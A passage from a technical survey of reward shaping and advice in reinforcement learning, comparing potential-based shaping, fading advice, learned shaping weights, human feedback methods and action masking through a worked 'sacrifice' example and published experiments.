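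A new agent whose estimates are all 0 scores cashing in at −6 and sacrificing at 0, so it tries the sacrifice first. Once it has learned what both moves are worth, the warning no longer affects its choice. The same is true of a mistaken warning. If the designer puts the −6 on sacrificing instead, the agent starts by cashing in, but the learned value of sacrificing and then finishing is 15, which becomes 9 after adding the −6. The agent still has to try the sacrifice often enough to learn this value.

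The correction works only if the agent chooses actions by comparing their values. A policy-gradient agent doesn't choose this way, so a designer who gave it only the reward term would teach it to exploit that term.

Wiewiora and his co-authors also proposed look-back advice, which uses the previous action instead of the next one:

Φ(s,a) − Φ(previous state, previous action)/γ

Cashing in now brings an immediate penalty of 6 and a compensating reward of 6/0.9 ≈ 6.7 one step later, which the designer must give even though the episode has ended. When the agent chooses an action, the only leftover term comes from its previous action, which it can no longer change, so it can choose by its learned values as usual. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues note in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* that the 2003 paper worked out the theory only for look-ahead advice.

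### Can any penalty be converted into a safe one?

Action potentials can be awkward to write. Suppose a designer wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in each. If the action leads from the first state to the second and the agent repeats it there, the added reward without discounting is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent gets no extra reward for moving between them. Most designers would rather write down the extra reward they want and let a program find the potential.

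In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to do this. While the agent learns its ordinary action values, it also learns a second set, Φ, from the designer's extra reward with the sign reversed. Once these values have settled,

Φ(s,a) = −(designer's reward) + γ × (average of Φ(s′,a′))

γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) therefore equals the designer's reward on average, so the agent receives that reward in the form of a potential. The team argued that because Φ starts at 0, the agent has nothing to add back to its learned values and can choose actions by those values alone.

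The sacrifice example shows that this is wrong. If the designer's extra reward is −6 for sacrificing, Φ(A, sacrifice) settles at 6, and the agent receives 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6 each time it sacrifices, the same as the plain penalty. Sacrificing and then finishing has a learned value of 3, so the agent cashes in. If a penalty changes the best policy, no conversion can apply it in full and leave the best policy unchanged.

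In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error in the proof. The proof sums the shaping rewards from the first step of training, which leaves only the initial value of Φ. But the agent makes nearly all its choices later, and summing from a later step leaves the value of Φ at that step. The agent should therefore add the current Φ to its learned values. In the example, this gives sacrificing the correct score of 3 + 6 = 9.

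The problem had not shown up in the 2015 experiments. One used a 20 by 20 grid with a reward only in the far corner, and the advice was a reward of 1 for every move right or down. When this was simply added to the normal reward, agents got worse over time because they found loops that earned it repeatedly. With the converted version, agents learned much faster than they did without advice. In the cart-pole task, the advice rewarded pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning, and the converted version gave the best results of five methods.

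Both pieces of advice were good, so neither experiment was a hard test of whether bad advice could do lasting harm. The grid result is somewhat surprising because, once Φ has settled, the converted advice gives the agent the same amount as the plain reward. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiment, moving back and forth forever would then earn about 50, while going straight to the goal would earn a little over 30. Φ may not have settled, since each run lasted only 100 episodes.

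Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice in a four-square grid by giving the agent an extra reward of 1 for moving away from the goal. Agents using the 2015 method never settled on the best route, even when they began by choosing at random half the time, but agents using the corrected choice rule did. When the advice was good, however, agents using the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

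They explain this by a time lag. Suppose Φ for a recommended action was −0.5 when the agent last updated its estimate for that action, so the estimate is 0.5 too high. If Φ has since fallen to −0.9, adding Φ back to correct the estimate makes the action look 0.4 worse than it is. Good advice keeps pushing Φ down, so the agent underrates the actions the designer recommends. Φ also starts at 0, so unlike look-ahead advice, it can't steer the agent before the agent has gained some experience.

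### Advice that fades to nothing

Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the task's reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task and, separately, learns Φ as the long-run total of the designer's extra rewards, this time with their original sign. It then chooses the action with the highest

Q(s,a) + ξΦ(s,a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. The agent is then an ordinary learner. Behboudian (2020) explains in a thesis also called *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that such a learner finds the best policy if it keeps trying every action in every state and uses a suitable learning rate. The guarantee therefore assumes that enough training remains after the advice ends.

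With a penalty of 6 on sacrificing, an agent that knows the sacrifice is worth 9 will choose it when 9 − 6ξ exceeds 4, or when ξ is below 5/6. If C is 50, this happens in episode 10. A beginner that values the sacrifice at 4.5 does not choose it until ξ is below 1/12, in episode 47. Until then, it visits state B only when it explores at random.

| Method | Bad advice (four-square grid) | Good advice |
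|---|---|---|
| Conversion from 2015 | never settles on the best route | faster than no advice in the large grid and cart-pole |
| Corrected conversion | finds the best route | slower than no advice in the four-square grid |
| Fading advice | finds the best route | faster than no advice in all three tasks |

The team tested bad advice only in the four-square grid, which an agent can master in a few episodes anyway. They also chose C separately for each kind of advice, and found that 5 worked best for bad advice and 50 for good. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is therefore won't know how quickly to withdraw it.

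Hwangbo and colleagues used the reverse schedule for their walking robot because they wanted the finished robot to save energy. A penalty meant only as advice is no longer needed once the agent can estimate the action's value without it.

### Correcting only the rewards that mislead

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, start from a weaker requirement than potential-based methods do. They require only that adding the extra rewards doesn't change which actions are best for the task. Potential-based shaping meets this requirement by making the total extra reward the same for every action in a state, which is stricter than necessary. For instance, doubling every task reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but no potential can produce that doubling.

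ADOPS keeps separate estimates of the task return and the extra return. It adjusts an extra reward only if it would put the actions in the wrong order. In the ideal version, which uses the values of the best policy, a penalty of 2 on sacrificing stays as it is, because sacrificing is still the best choice. A penalty of 6 also stays, but ADOPS subtracts slightly more than 1 from the reward for cashing in, so that cashing in returns just under 3 and sacrificing returns 3.

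Since the agent doesn't have these values during training, the practical version compares each action with the average result of the agent's current policy. The proof that this preserves the best policies assumes that the estimates are accurate and that training never settles on a policy that would clearly improve if the agent changed one action in one state. However, the method doesn't require tasks to have episodes.

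However, judging actions by the agent's current skill has a drawback. A penalty on cashing in can help a beginner that plays poorly in B by sending it there to practise. ADOPS would cancel this benefit if cashing in is the better move at the beginner's current level of skill.

Forbes and colleagues tested the method in one game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents learn little without extra rewards. The extra rewards were bonuses for novelty, not penalties. They came from random network distillation (RND), which rewards observations that a neural network predicts badly.

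In *Montezuma's Revenge*, earlier methods of protecting the best policy did worse than the bonus alone. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) proposed subtracting all of an episode's bonuses on its last step, which worked in small grid worlds. But an episode of *Montezuma's Revenge* can last 4,500 steps. With γ = 0.99, cancelling an early bonus on the last step of such an episode takes a deduction around 10¹⁹ times as large as the bonus. The agents learned to stand still and never scored a point. Subtracting each bonus one step after it was given avoided such large deductions, but the agents still scored less than with the bonus alone.

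Fading the bonus to zero, as in PIES, worked well at first, but scores dropped rapidly as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and they never recovered. The game was so hard that the agent still needed the extra reward at that point.

All three versions of ADOPS scored higher than these earlier methods. The most successful version began with unaltered bonuses and phased in the corrections as the agent's value estimates improved. It also did better than the bonus alone, with a p-value of 0.038 from 20 runs of each. This is modest evidence from a single game, and how well the method handles penalties on actions is still unknown.

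### Learning how much weight a penalty deserves

A designer can also let training determine the weight of each penalty. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, give the agent this reward:

task reward + z(s,a) × extra reward

The weight z can differ for every action in every state. Training alternates between improving the policy under the combined reward and adjusting the weights so that the resulting policy earns more reward from the task alone. Adjusting the weights requires an estimate of how changing them would change the policy, and the team tried three ways of estimating this.

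If sacrificing carries a penalty of 6, an agent that sacrifices and then finishes gets a return of 9 − 6z, so sacrificing is the best choice whenever z is below 5/6. The weights can also become negative, which turns a penalty into a bonus.

In the cart-pole task, *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) penalised the agent by 0.1 whenever the pole's lean decreased, which is what a good player should achieve. Agents trained with the plain penalty dropped the pole early throughout training. Two of the three versions with learned weights made the weights negative and kept the pole up for around 180 of a possible 200 steps, or longer in one form of the task. One reviewer objected, in the reviews NeurIPS published, that the penalty was not really harmful because the agent only had to reverse its sign. A harder test used random extra rewards between −1 and 1. The best version kept the pole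 up for about 170 steps when the agent could vary the force of its push, and about 150 when it could only choose between fixed pushes.

A single weight for the whole task was enough when the advice was entirely good or entirely bad, and the agent learned it faster than separate weights. Separate weights did better when the advice was good if the pole leaned right and bad if it leaned left. A designer's opinion about an action is also often right in most positions but wrong in some.

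The method doesn't guarantee that the best policy remains the best once penalties are added. Another reviewer pointed out that it protects that policy only indirectly, and only if learning goes well enough for long enough. The agent must also have seen the rewards that good play brings. If it always blunders after a sacrifice, its task rewards give it no reason to reduce the weight of a penalty on sacrificing.

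Hu and colleagues also trained simulated robots with an extra reward that became a penalty when the average force in their joints exceeded a limit. In the hopping task, two versions of their method first reduced the force, then increased it again, and earned far more task reward than the other methods. But the limit came from earlier work on safety, and a third reviewer asked what happens to safety when the agent learns to override it. The agent is right to ignore the penalty if strong forces are only a clumsy way to hop. But if they could break the robot or hurt someone, the task reward has to account for the damage, because the method uses only that reward to decide which penalties to keep.

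### Requiring an improvement on the task

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, set a condition on the results instead of on the form of the extra rewards. Their method, HEPO, trains two policies at once. One, π_H, learns only from the designer's extra rewards. The other, π, learns from both kinds of reward under a constraint:

maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

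J is the return from the task and H is the return from the extra rewards. If π does worse on the task than π_H, the program increases the weight of the task reward. If it does better, the program lowers that weight again, but never below its original level.

The constraint prevents the agent from doing worse than it would by following the advice alone, but it doesn't guarantee the best policy. If the only extra reward is −6 for sacrificing, π_H cashes in and earns 4 from the task. Cashing in also satisfies the constraint for π, and its combined return of 4 is higher than the 3 from sacrificing.

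EIPO, an earlier method by Chen and colleagues, uses a policy trained only on the task reward as a stricter benchmark. If that policy learns to sacrifice and finish, the benchmark is 9, and cashing in no longer satisfies the constraint. The guarantee is therefore only as good as what an agent can learn without advice. In complex robot tasks this is often very little, so Lee and colleagues chose the other benchmark.

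On 29 simulated robot tasks with rewards designed by experts, HEPO had a 62% chance of beating a policy trained only on the experts' extra rewards. EIPO did better than training on the task reward alone, but didn't beat the policy trained on the extra rewards.

The team then asked twelve graduate students to write rewards for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet. Two of the rewards had a sign error that rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. On a scale where 1 is the result of ordinary training with the expert reward, policies trained on the students' rewards alone typically scored 0.44, and HEPO scored 0.94. HEPO was clearly better for nine of the twelve rewards. Lee and colleagues suggest that it works better with badly chosen weights, such as a penalty on the arm's actions that one student weighted at 1 instead of the experts' 7.5.

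Potential-based shaping scored 0.00 in the same test. Its guarantee doesn't cover how quickly an agent learns, though Lee and colleagues conclude from their results that the guarantee "rarely holds in practice". The comparison also used the students' rewards as potentials, and a reward that works well when given at every step can make a poor potential. For example, if the potential is a penalty on effort, steady effort has almost no effect on the agent's reward, and the agent gets a bonus each time it reduces its effort.

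## Can advice go into the agent's starting point or its choices instead?

Sutton and Barto suggest putting knowledge about how to play into the agent's first value estimates or its first policy. A designer can also let advice influence which action the agent picks without changing the reward. Mistaken advice of this kind doesn't redefine the task, but it can still stop the agent from finding the best policy. The harm depends largely on how long the advice keeps influencing the agent.

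### Starting values

Wiewiora proved in 2003 that a Q-learning agent's initial estimates can have the same effect as potential-based shaping. The proof compares an agent that receives shaping rewards based on a potential Φ with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimate for every action in state s. If both agents have the same experiences, each update changes their estimates by the same amount.

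In the sacrifice example, suppose Φ(B) is −6 and each update replaces the old estimate completely. The first agent starts with every estimate at 0, while the second starts with −6 for both moves in B.

| Move | Change with shaping rewards | Change with starting values |
|---|---|---|
| sacrifice | (0 − 5.4 + 0.9 × 0) − 0 = −5.4 | (0 + 0.9 × (−6)) − 0 = −5.4 |
| finish | (10 + 6) − 0 = 16 | 10 − (−6) = 16 |

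The first agent now values finishing at 16 and the second values it at 10, its true worth in the task.

In general, if the two agents' estimates have changed equally so far, the second agent's are higher by Φ(s) in each state s. Its next update therefore includes an extra γΦ(s′) from the new state and an extra −Φ(s) from the old one, which add up to the shaping reward.

Both agents also choose actions in the same way if their choices depend only on the differences between the estimates in a state. This is true of agents that always take the action with the highest estimate, agents that sometimes pick at random instead, and agents that use the common soft-max rule, which gives actions with higher estimates higher probabilities. The result also holds for Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next.

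Wiewiora recommends starting values over shaping rewards when the agent can keep a table of states. In tasks with continuous states, shaping may still help, because the designer can use any function of the state as a potential, even one that the agent's estimates can't represent.

Starting values can also differ between actions, so a designer can give a doubtful move a low first estimate. This advice fades only when the agent tries the move. If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the new result, 35% of the starting value remains in the estimate after ten tries. Suppose the sacrifice starts at −6 and cashing in at 0. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate cashes in, which raises that estimate towards 4, so it never tries the sacrifice.

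The designer can avoid this by starting all the estimates high and the doubtful move's slightly lower, so that the advice delays the move without ruling it out. If cashing in and both moves in B start at 10 and the sacrifice starts at 5, the agent cashes in first. With full updates, the estimate for cashing in drops to 4, so the agent tries the sacrifice next.

### A starting policy

An agent can also start with a policy copied from demonstrations. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of AlphaStar, which first learned to play the video game StarCraft II from human play. In their experiments with simulated robots, copying recorded behaviour did not produce a good policy, but a standard learning algorithm improved faster when it started from the copied policy.

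As the first section showed, an agent that starts out sacrificing and finishing will keep doing so under a penalty of 2. But if the demonstrators never sacrificed, the agent may rarely try it.

Further training can take the agent far from its starting policy, and designers often penalise it for moving away. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the standard objective for training language models on human preferences:

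maximise the average of [reward − β × KL(new policy, starting policy)]

The KL divergence measures how different the new policy is from the starting policy. It averages the logarithm of (new probability ÷ starting probability) over the actions the new policy takes, so it is large when the new policy often takes actions that the starting policy rarely took. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

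Unlike the starting policy, this penalty lasts as long as β stays above zero, and it can change the best behaviour. Suppose the starting policy sacrifices 5% of the time and always finishes in B. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the starting odds of sacrificing by e^(5/β), where 5 is the gap in value between sacrificing and cashing in. The agent then sacrifices 89% of the time with β = 1, 39% with β = 2 and 13% with β = 5. If the starting policy never sacrifices, the divergence for doing so is infinite, so even a tiny β rules it out.

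The designer can avoid a lasting penalty by removing the advice's influence during training. In *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* (2025), a model that interprets pictures and text suggests actions, and an extra term in training makes the agent more likely to take them. The term switches off whenever the agent's own estimates already favour the suggested action, because otherwise the agent would settle on that action too quickly. After a fixed number of steps, the term is removed. The method is designed to find a policy that small changes can't improve, which may not be the best policy. So if early advice taught the agent to cash in, the agent could keep doing so after the term is gone.

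### Advice at the moment of choice

A person watching an agent can often tell which moves look good but not how much they are worth. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) compares eight ways to use such judgements. Trainers first expressed approval or disapproval while an agent practised the mountain car task, and a program learned to predict this feedback. Its prediction for action a in state s is H(s,a). Knox and Stone then gave these predictions to a Sarsa agent that also received the task's own reward of −1 per step.

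The experiments used predictions based on feedback from two of 19 trainers, one typical and one whose feedback had produced the best driving. The table gives results over runs of 500 episodes, with low starting estimates and the best setting found for each method. It compares them with the better of two versions of Sarsa without advice.

| Use of the predictions | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Action biasing: add w × H to the estimates, but only when choosing an action | highest with both trainers |
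| Control sharing: with probability p, take the action with the highest H | second highest |
| Add w × H to the reward | higher than without advice |
| Q augmentation: add a fixed multiple of H to the estimates when choosing and when updating | higher than without advice |
| Start with estimates proportional to H | no consistent gain |
| Use the highest H in each state as a potential | little effect |
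| Add an action that means "do what the trainer prefers" | higher with the best trainer, much lower with the typical one |
| Give H to the agent as an extra input | lower than without advice |

The weight w and the probability p shrank by 2% after each episode, so the advice lost half its influence about every 34 episodes. Knox and Stone think this gradual withdrawal helped, since three of the four most successful methods used it and none of the four least successful did.

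The advice also seems to have improved the final policy. After 900 episodes, Sarsa agents without advice still needed about 99 or 103 steps to reach the flag, depending on their starting estimates. Almost all the methods that had improved final performance took fewer steps than this within 500 episodes.

High starting estimates encouraged exploration in earlier sections, but here they undermined the advice. The agent tries the trainer's favourite actions most, so the estimates for those actions fall first and soon drop below those for actions it has ignored. Starting the estimates at −120, roughly the return of a fairly good driver, largely solved this, because the estimates for good actions then rose when the agent tried them.

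The sacrifice example shows why it can help to keep advice out of the reward. Suppose a trainer mistakenly penalises the sacrifice by 6, and the agent already finishes in B. If the penalty is part of the reward, the agent learns to value the sacrifice at 3. After the advice has faded, the agent still has to relearn the true value of 9 by making a move it now avoids. With action biasing, the estimate stays at 9, and the agent sacrifices again once w is below 5/6, as with the fading advice in the previous section. If w shrinks by 2% per episode, this takes ten episodes, or about 123 for a beginner that values the sacrifice at 4.5 and doesn't explore at random.

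In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone retested the four best methods and added the cart-pole task. In both tasks, action biasing and control sharing beat both plain Sarsa and the trainer's predictions used alone, in total reward and final performance. Q augmentation came next. Adding the predictions to the reward had no significant effect on cart-pole, even at the best strength tested. They concluded that advice worked better the more directly it affected the agent's choices, and worse the more it affected the updates to the agent's estimates.

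They also let a trainer step in while the agent was learning. The advice gained influence in situations where the trainer had recently given feedback, and faded elsewhere. On cart-pole, even the least successful version earned almost twice as much reward as Sarsa alone. But they ran each version only three times, and the trainer was one of the researchers.

*LANPO* (2025) uses a related division of labour to train language models. Written feedback on past attempts guides what the model tries next, while numerical rewards determine which attempts training reinforces. Simpler ways of adding written feedback had leaked information to the model or made its behaviour collapse.

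### A "no" as evidence

Action biasing still requires someone to decide how many points a "no" is worth. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed treating it as evidence about which action is right. Their method, Advise, assumes that a trainer's label of "right" or "wrong" is correct with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a best action is

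C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, a single "wrong" for the sacrifice gives a 20% probability that it is the best move. The agent also estimates from experience how likely each move is to be the best, multiplies the two sets of probabilities, and rescales them to add up to 1. If experience alone gives the sacrifice a 95% probability, the "wrong" reduces this to 83%. If experience doesn't favour either choice, the result is 20%. The agent's experience can therefore outweigh the advice without a schedule for phasing the advice out.

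Griffith and colleagues tested this with a simulated trainer in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. In the table, 0 is the reward an agent earned over 300 episodes without feedback, and 1 is the maximum possible.

| Method | Pac-Man, all labels right | Frogger, all labels right | Pac-Man, 80% right | Frogger, 80% right | Pac-Man, 55% right | Frogger, 55% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
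| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | −0.33 | 0.05 |
| Feedback added to reward | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 | −0.47 | 0.00 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 | −2.87 | −0.32 |

In the 80% case, the trainer labelled only half of the agent's actions. In the other cases, it labelled all of them.

The researchers gave Advise an advantage by supplying it with the labels' accuracy. They tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and kept those settings when the feedback got worse, which helps explain why control sharing collapsed in Pac-Man. In a larger Frogger game with 33,360 states, Advise still helped, but the other methods had almost no effect because their advice faded before the agent had learned much.

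Adding feedback to the reward also caused loops. In Frogger, the agent could get stuck in one if each label was worth more than 1 point. In Pac-Man, it sometimes moved back and forth between two squares until a ghost approached.

Advise assumes that the trainer knows the right action and gives wrong labels only by chance, a weakness that these tests did not cover. A person who believes that sacrifices are mistakes will make the same error every time. With C = 0.8, ten "wrong" labels reduce the odds of sacrificing by a factor of about a million, although they reflect one opinion repeated ten times. The agent would then sacrifice so rarely that it would gather little evidence against that opinion.

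Treating advice as evidence requires a good model of the adviser. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies when an agent should ask a language model for advice. In its experiments with real language models, the agent considers the action the model proposes but does not treat the reply as a calibrated clue about the task. In an artificial problem where the researchers knew exactly how replies depended on the task, using the replies as clues earned more reward than considering the proposed action alone. With an incorrect shortcut for using the clues, the agent estimated the value of asking no better than an agent that never asked.

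### Why a person's "no" is often not a reward

People's feedback on an action often depends on how well the agent behaved earlier, although a reward for that action shouldn't. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. In the first two episodes, each dog either walked straight across those squares, took an unnecessary detour around them, or used the shortest permitted route. In the third, every dog took the detour.

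On average, the first step of that detour earned approval only when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average feedback was +9.8 if the dog had previously crossed the forbidden squares, −18.3 if it had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 if it had been using the best route.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that such feedback resembles an advantage, which also depends on the agent's current policy. In the sacrifice example, an agent that sacrifices and then always blunders gets 0, so cashing in has an advantage of 4. Once the agent has learned to finish, its policy returns 9, and cashing in has an advantage of −5. A sensible trainer would therefore praise cashing in at first and criticise it later. A program that treated both comments as rewards for the same action would average them, even though each judges the action against a different policy.

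The experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. If a dog always takes the detour, taking it again has an advantage of 0, yet people gave the dog clearly negative feedback. They may have been comparing its behaviour with what they wanted as well as with what it had done before.

The team's learning method, COACH, uses each comment to adjust the policy directly:

change in policy = learning rate × feedback × (direction that makes the action more likely)

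Praise always makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. If the feedback equals the advantage, this is a policy-gradient method and settles on a policy that small changes can't improve.

The team compared COACH with TAMER, Knox and Stone's earlier method, which learns to predict trainers' feedback and treats each comment as an example of the score an action should have. The researchers first praised a robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, and they praised it once. This single comment was weaker than the earlier burst, so TAMER lowered the score for staying still and the robot drove forward. With COACH, the same praise would have strengthened the behaviour.

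A researcher used COACH to teach a real robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but not the two that combined several skills. The only trainer was an expert, so this demonstration doesn't show how well other people would do.

People also use rewards and punishments to tell a learner what they want. In 2019, Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering a garden (*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*). Participants rated single steps on a scale from −1 (an electric shock) to +1 (treats). Thirty-six of them gave feedback that let a dog earn a net reward by walking in a loop.

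One such loop goes up the path, through the garden and back to the start. If the trainer gives +1 for each correct step and −1 for each wrong one, the dog gets three rewards on the path, two punishments in the garden and another reward for leaving it. The total is +2 per lap, and the participants' real ratings averaged +1.2. The punishments are a clear message to stay out of the garden, but they are too small to keep out a dog that wants as many points as possible.

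In three further experiments, each with 180 participants, people trained learning programs interactively. Programs that treated feedback as a signal of the right action learned the whole task. Programs that maximised total feedback learned to stay on the path but did not reliably enter the house, which would end the episode and the rewards. Simulated trainers that mainly rewarded entering the house could teach both kinds of program, so the task was not too hard for the programs that maximised feedback.

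People did not remove the loops even when the programs exploited them, and the programs that were better at maximising reward were generally harder to train. In another experiment, people trained a virtual dog that was programmed to improve. They praised correct steps less over time, but still gave some praise after the dog had done the task perfectly for a simulated week. A later study, *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the message.

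An engineer writing a reward function may think more carefully about loops than these participants, who were giving feedback to a learner. But an engineer who adds people's reactions to the reward can create loops that none of those people intended.

### Looking less far ahead at first

A designer with a rough idea of what each state is worth can use it to shorten the agent's planning horizon early in training. Cheng and colleagues call such a guess a heuristic, h(s). Their method, HuRL, temporarily trains the agent with a different reward and a lower discount factor:

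reward = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′), discount factor = λγ

When λ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward and the guess for the next state. As training continues, λ rises towards 1, the guess loses its influence, and the agent returns to the original task. If γ = 0.99 and λ = 1, the agent effectively looks about 100 steps ahead. Setting λ to 0.95 reduces this to about 17 steps, which makes it easier to work out which actions led to which rewards.

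In the sacrifice example, sacrificing is worth 0.9(1 − λ)h(B) + 9λ to an agent that always finishes, and cashing in is still worth 4.

| Guess for B | When sacrificing is better than cashing in |
|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | for any λ |
| 5 | for any λ |
| 0 | when λ is above 0.44 |
| −6 | when λ is above 0.65 |

A good guess can also make up for a beginner's lack of skill. An agent that finishes only a third of the time would normally average 3 from a sacrifice and so avoid it. With the correct guess for B, it values the sacrifice at 9 − 6λ, so it keeps going to B to practise while λ is below 0.83.

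Potential-based shaping with the same guess would leave the best policy unchanged from the start, but the agent would still have to look as far ahead as before. HuRL gives up that guarantee while λ is below 1 in exchange for faster learning. Cheng and colleagues divide the resulting loss into two parts. One comes from the agent's failure to solve the easier task perfectly, and the other, the bias, from the difference between that task and the real one. Lowering λ usually reduces the first and can increase the second. If each guess is within ε of the state's true value, the bias costs at most

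ε × (1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9, this limit is about 30ε when λ = 0.5 and 3.6ε when λ = 0.9. At λ = 1, there is no bias.

Adding the same amount to every guess makes no difference, so the guesses can be useful even if their overall level is wrong. Cheng and colleagues show this in a row of ten squares, where there is a small reward on the left and the agent has to accept a penalty to reach larger total rewards on the right. They took one set of guesses from the average returns of an agent that moved at random, and another from those of a short-sighted agent that did better from the starting square. The random agent's returns were the better guide because they rose and fell in much the same places as the true values. HuRL found the best policy with them even when λ was 0.5 or less, but with the short-sighted agent's returns it failed at 0.5 and succeeded only when λ was closer to 1.

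The theory favours cautious guesses, because an overestimate can attract the agent to states that aren't worth visiting. But guesses that are too low for states on the best route also cause harm. A designer makes this error by lowering the guess for state B because a sacrifice looks like a mistake.

The team tested HuRL on five simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs for each method. In a reaching task where the robot got −1 per step until it reached the target, guesses based on its distance from the target led to much faster learning. A standard algorithm did poorly on this task, with or without potential-based shaping. In the other four tasks, the guesses came from recordings of earlier policies. HuRL usually learned faster there too, but it gained little in one task and may have settled on a worse policy in another.

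For the hopping robot, an almost constant λ of 0.95 worked best, and performance fell when λ was above 0.98. The researchers chose the λ schedule separately for each task and set of guesses, which a designer may not have the resources to do. They suggest that future versions could adjust λ during training based on how good the guesses turn out to be.

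## Should some actions be ruled out instead of penalised?

Advice can influence an agent's choices while leaving every action available. A designer can instead remove an action from the options in a particular state, which researchers call action masking. Masking is common in games, where the rules forbid many moves in each position and the agent gains nothing by trying them.

Policy networks usually give each action a score and turn the scores into probabilities with the soft-max rule, which divides e^score for each action by the sum of e^score over all actions. To mask an action, the program replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before applying the rule. The action's probability becomes practically zero, and the other probabilities grow in proportion so that they add up to 1.

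*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that all start with a score of 1. The agent takes the first action and gets a reward of 1.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without a mask | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Direction of the update | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
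| Probability with action 3 masked | 33% | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| Direction of the update | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

With the mask, the update doesn't change the third action's score, so the agent learns nothing about that action. Huang and Ontañón prove that the update is still a correct policy gradient for the masked policy. This holds because, in any state, the mask either leaves a score alone or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable.

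### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón then compared masks with penalties in μRTS, a small real-time strategy game. The agent had to harvest resources, and received a reward of 1 for picking up a resource and another 1 for bringing it to the base. For each move, it had to choose a square containing a unit it could command, and usually only two squares did. A random choice was therefore valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and about 0.35% of the time on the largest.

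Some agents could choose any square and received a penalty for each invalid action. Others had a mask that let them choose only valid units to command or attack. The table gives the average reward per episode at the end of training, over four runs. For the last column, the researchers trained agents with the mask, then tested them without it.

| Map | No penalty | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 | Mask | Mask removed |
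|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 30.3 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 40 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 40 | 17.4 |

On the three larger maps, most penalised agents learned to command only valid units, but they harvested almost nothing. They usually received their first reward within the first 4% of training, so a complete lack of rewards doesn't explain the failure. An agent could presumably avoid penalties by choosing one of its own units and leaving it idle, since the game includes an action for doing nothing. Agents with no penalty did no better, because they wasted nearly all of their 200 moves on invalid units.

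Agents trained with the mask did not need to learn which squares were valid. Without it on the 16 × 16 map, they chose an invalid square about 165 times per episode, but still harvested far more than the penalised agents.

The researchers also tried applying the mask to the agent's choices but not to its updates. This worked about as well as the full mask on most maps, but on the largest one it took 49% of the training time to reach the target score, compared with 18% for the full mask. The policy also changed much more sharply between updates.

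A mask has an easy job in this game, because an invalid command never achieves anything and removing it loses nothing.

### Actions that disappear before the agent needs them

Training can make an agent less likely to take an action in places it has never visited. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that has to walk along a corridor and then descend a staircase. Descending is useless in the corridor, so training lowers its probability there. The agent's neural network shares many parameters between the two places, so the probability of descending also falls at the staircase before the agent reaches it.

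They prove that, under certain conditions, the probability of descending when the agent first reaches the staircase is at most

e^(−K)/n

where n is the number of actions and K is the total downward push from all the updates so far. With ten actions, the probability starts at 10%. It is at most 0.07% when K = 5, and about 1 in 220,000 when K = 10. The push grows with how much worse the action is than the agent's usual play, so a penalty for invalid actions makes it stronger, at least at first.

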